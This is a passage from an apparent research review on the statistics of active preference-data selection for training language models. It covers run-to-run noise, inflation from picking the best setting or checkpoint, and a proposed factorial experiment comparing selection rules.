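Many experiments train each method only three times. If two methods vary equally between runs, the difference between their averages must exceed about 2.3 standard deviations to be significant at the usual 5% level. With a standard deviation of three points, this threshold is about seven points, which is larger than most of the gains reported for exploration bonuses. Even with a standard deviation of only two points, reliably detecting a two-point gain would take about 17 runs per method.

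The collapsed runs in Oh and colleagues' experiments also distort win rates. In one setting, APL trailed random selection by 37 points on average, but the spread between runs suggests that a single collapse accounted for about 20 of those points. Reporting how often runs collapse and separately comparing the runs that didn't would be more informative than a single average.

Estimates of label efficiency are especially sensitive to noise because learning curves are so flat. Suppose a curve has the form that Asghari and colleagues fitted, with an exponent of 0.1 made up for illustration. At a win rate of 70%, an error of one percentage point then changes the estimated number of labels by about 40%, so a measured twofold saving could easily be 1.4-fold or 2.8-fold.

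Reporting the best of many noisy measurements can also create apparent gains. Wang tested accuracy 20 to 25 times during each run and recorded the largest gain for each combination of policy and judge. The largest of these gains was 3.7 points, about one standard error for a test of 200 problems, even though training had produced no detectable improvement.

The same effect probably raised some scores in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. If the 12 ensemble settings tried for a rule were equally good, the highest-scoring one would on average score 1.6 standard deviations above their true level. The benchmark gain of DRTS had a standard deviation of 0.006 across seeds, so choosing the best setting would add about 0.010. The average gain over five new seeds was 0.013 below the published gain. On RewardBench 2, the expected drop by the same calculation was 0.041, and the actual drop was 0.035.

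Choosing the best checkpoint inflates the final score less if that score comes from different prompts. Asghari and colleagues saved their offline policy every 160 updates, picked the best version on one set of 1,000 prompts and reported its win rate on another. This protects the offline baseline's score from a late collapse in training without greatly inflating it, so a badly timed measurement of offline training is unlikely to explain the tenfold saving.

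### A factorial experiment

Most of the experiments change several things at once. A factorial experiment would instead test every combination of the factors that might explain a gain:

- Freshness: responses from the starting model or from the current policy.
- Pool size: 4 or 16 candidates per prompt. A pool of two contains only one pair, so a rule would have nothing to choose.
- Selection rule: random, based on a point estimate of reward, or based on disagreement within an ensemble.
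- Quality gap: pairs whose true rewards differ by less than 1, or by 2 to 3.

This gives 24 combinations. With a simulated rater, the researchers know the true rewards. They can restrict every rule to pairs with the required gap and leave out prompts that have no such pair. A developer wouldn't know the true rewards, but here that knowledge gives all the rules the same help.

Existing experiments cover parts of this design:

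| Experiment | Source of responses | Candidates | Selection rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Existing dataset | 16 existing pairs | Random, point estimate, ensemble |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Fixed policy | 2 for random, 100 for the others | Random, point estimate, ensemble |
| SEA | Starting model and current policy | 2 for random, 20 for SEA | Random, APL, ensemble |
| Asghari and colleagues | Starting model and current policy | 2 offline, 16 online | Random for both, ensemble online |
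| Oh and colleagues | Current policy | Same for both rules | Random, APL |
| *ActiveUltraFeedback* | 30 other models | 30, with smaller pools for DRTS | Random, best against worst, ensemble |

Lanchantin and colleagues varied freshness but always paired the best response with the worst. Pan and colleagues, and Geng and colleagues, studied the quality gap but didn't test active selection. No experiment in the table compares different selection rules on pairs with the same quality gap.

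To isolate the effect of epistemic uncertainty, an experiment would compare the ensemble rule with the point-estimate rule, using the same pool and the same gap. Both rules should use the same trained ensemble, so that neither has a better reward model. The point-estimate rule would use only the average prediction and choose the pair closest to 50%. The ensemble rule would choose the pair on which the members disagree most. If the ensemble rule produced a better policy, the most likely reason would be that it distinguishes ignorance from a close call.

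Two experiments come closest to isolating the effect of epistemic uncertainty, because each compared a rule that uses it with one that doesn't, on pools of equal size. Gleave and Irving reported a null result, while double Thompson sampling outperformed Boltzmann exploration. Neither experiment matched the quality gap or trained the policy, so the effect on a policy that is learning remains unmeasured.

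The full design also makes good use of each run, since three runs per combination would give 24 runs for each selection rule, or 72 in all. If the standard deviation across runs is three points, the standard error of the difference between two rules falls from 2.4 points with three runs each to 0.9 with 24. Estimates would be less precise for differences that appear only in some combinations, such as an ensemble that helps with old responses but not with fresh ones. Bandit theory predicts that kind of difference, so researchers should use any extra runs to measure it.
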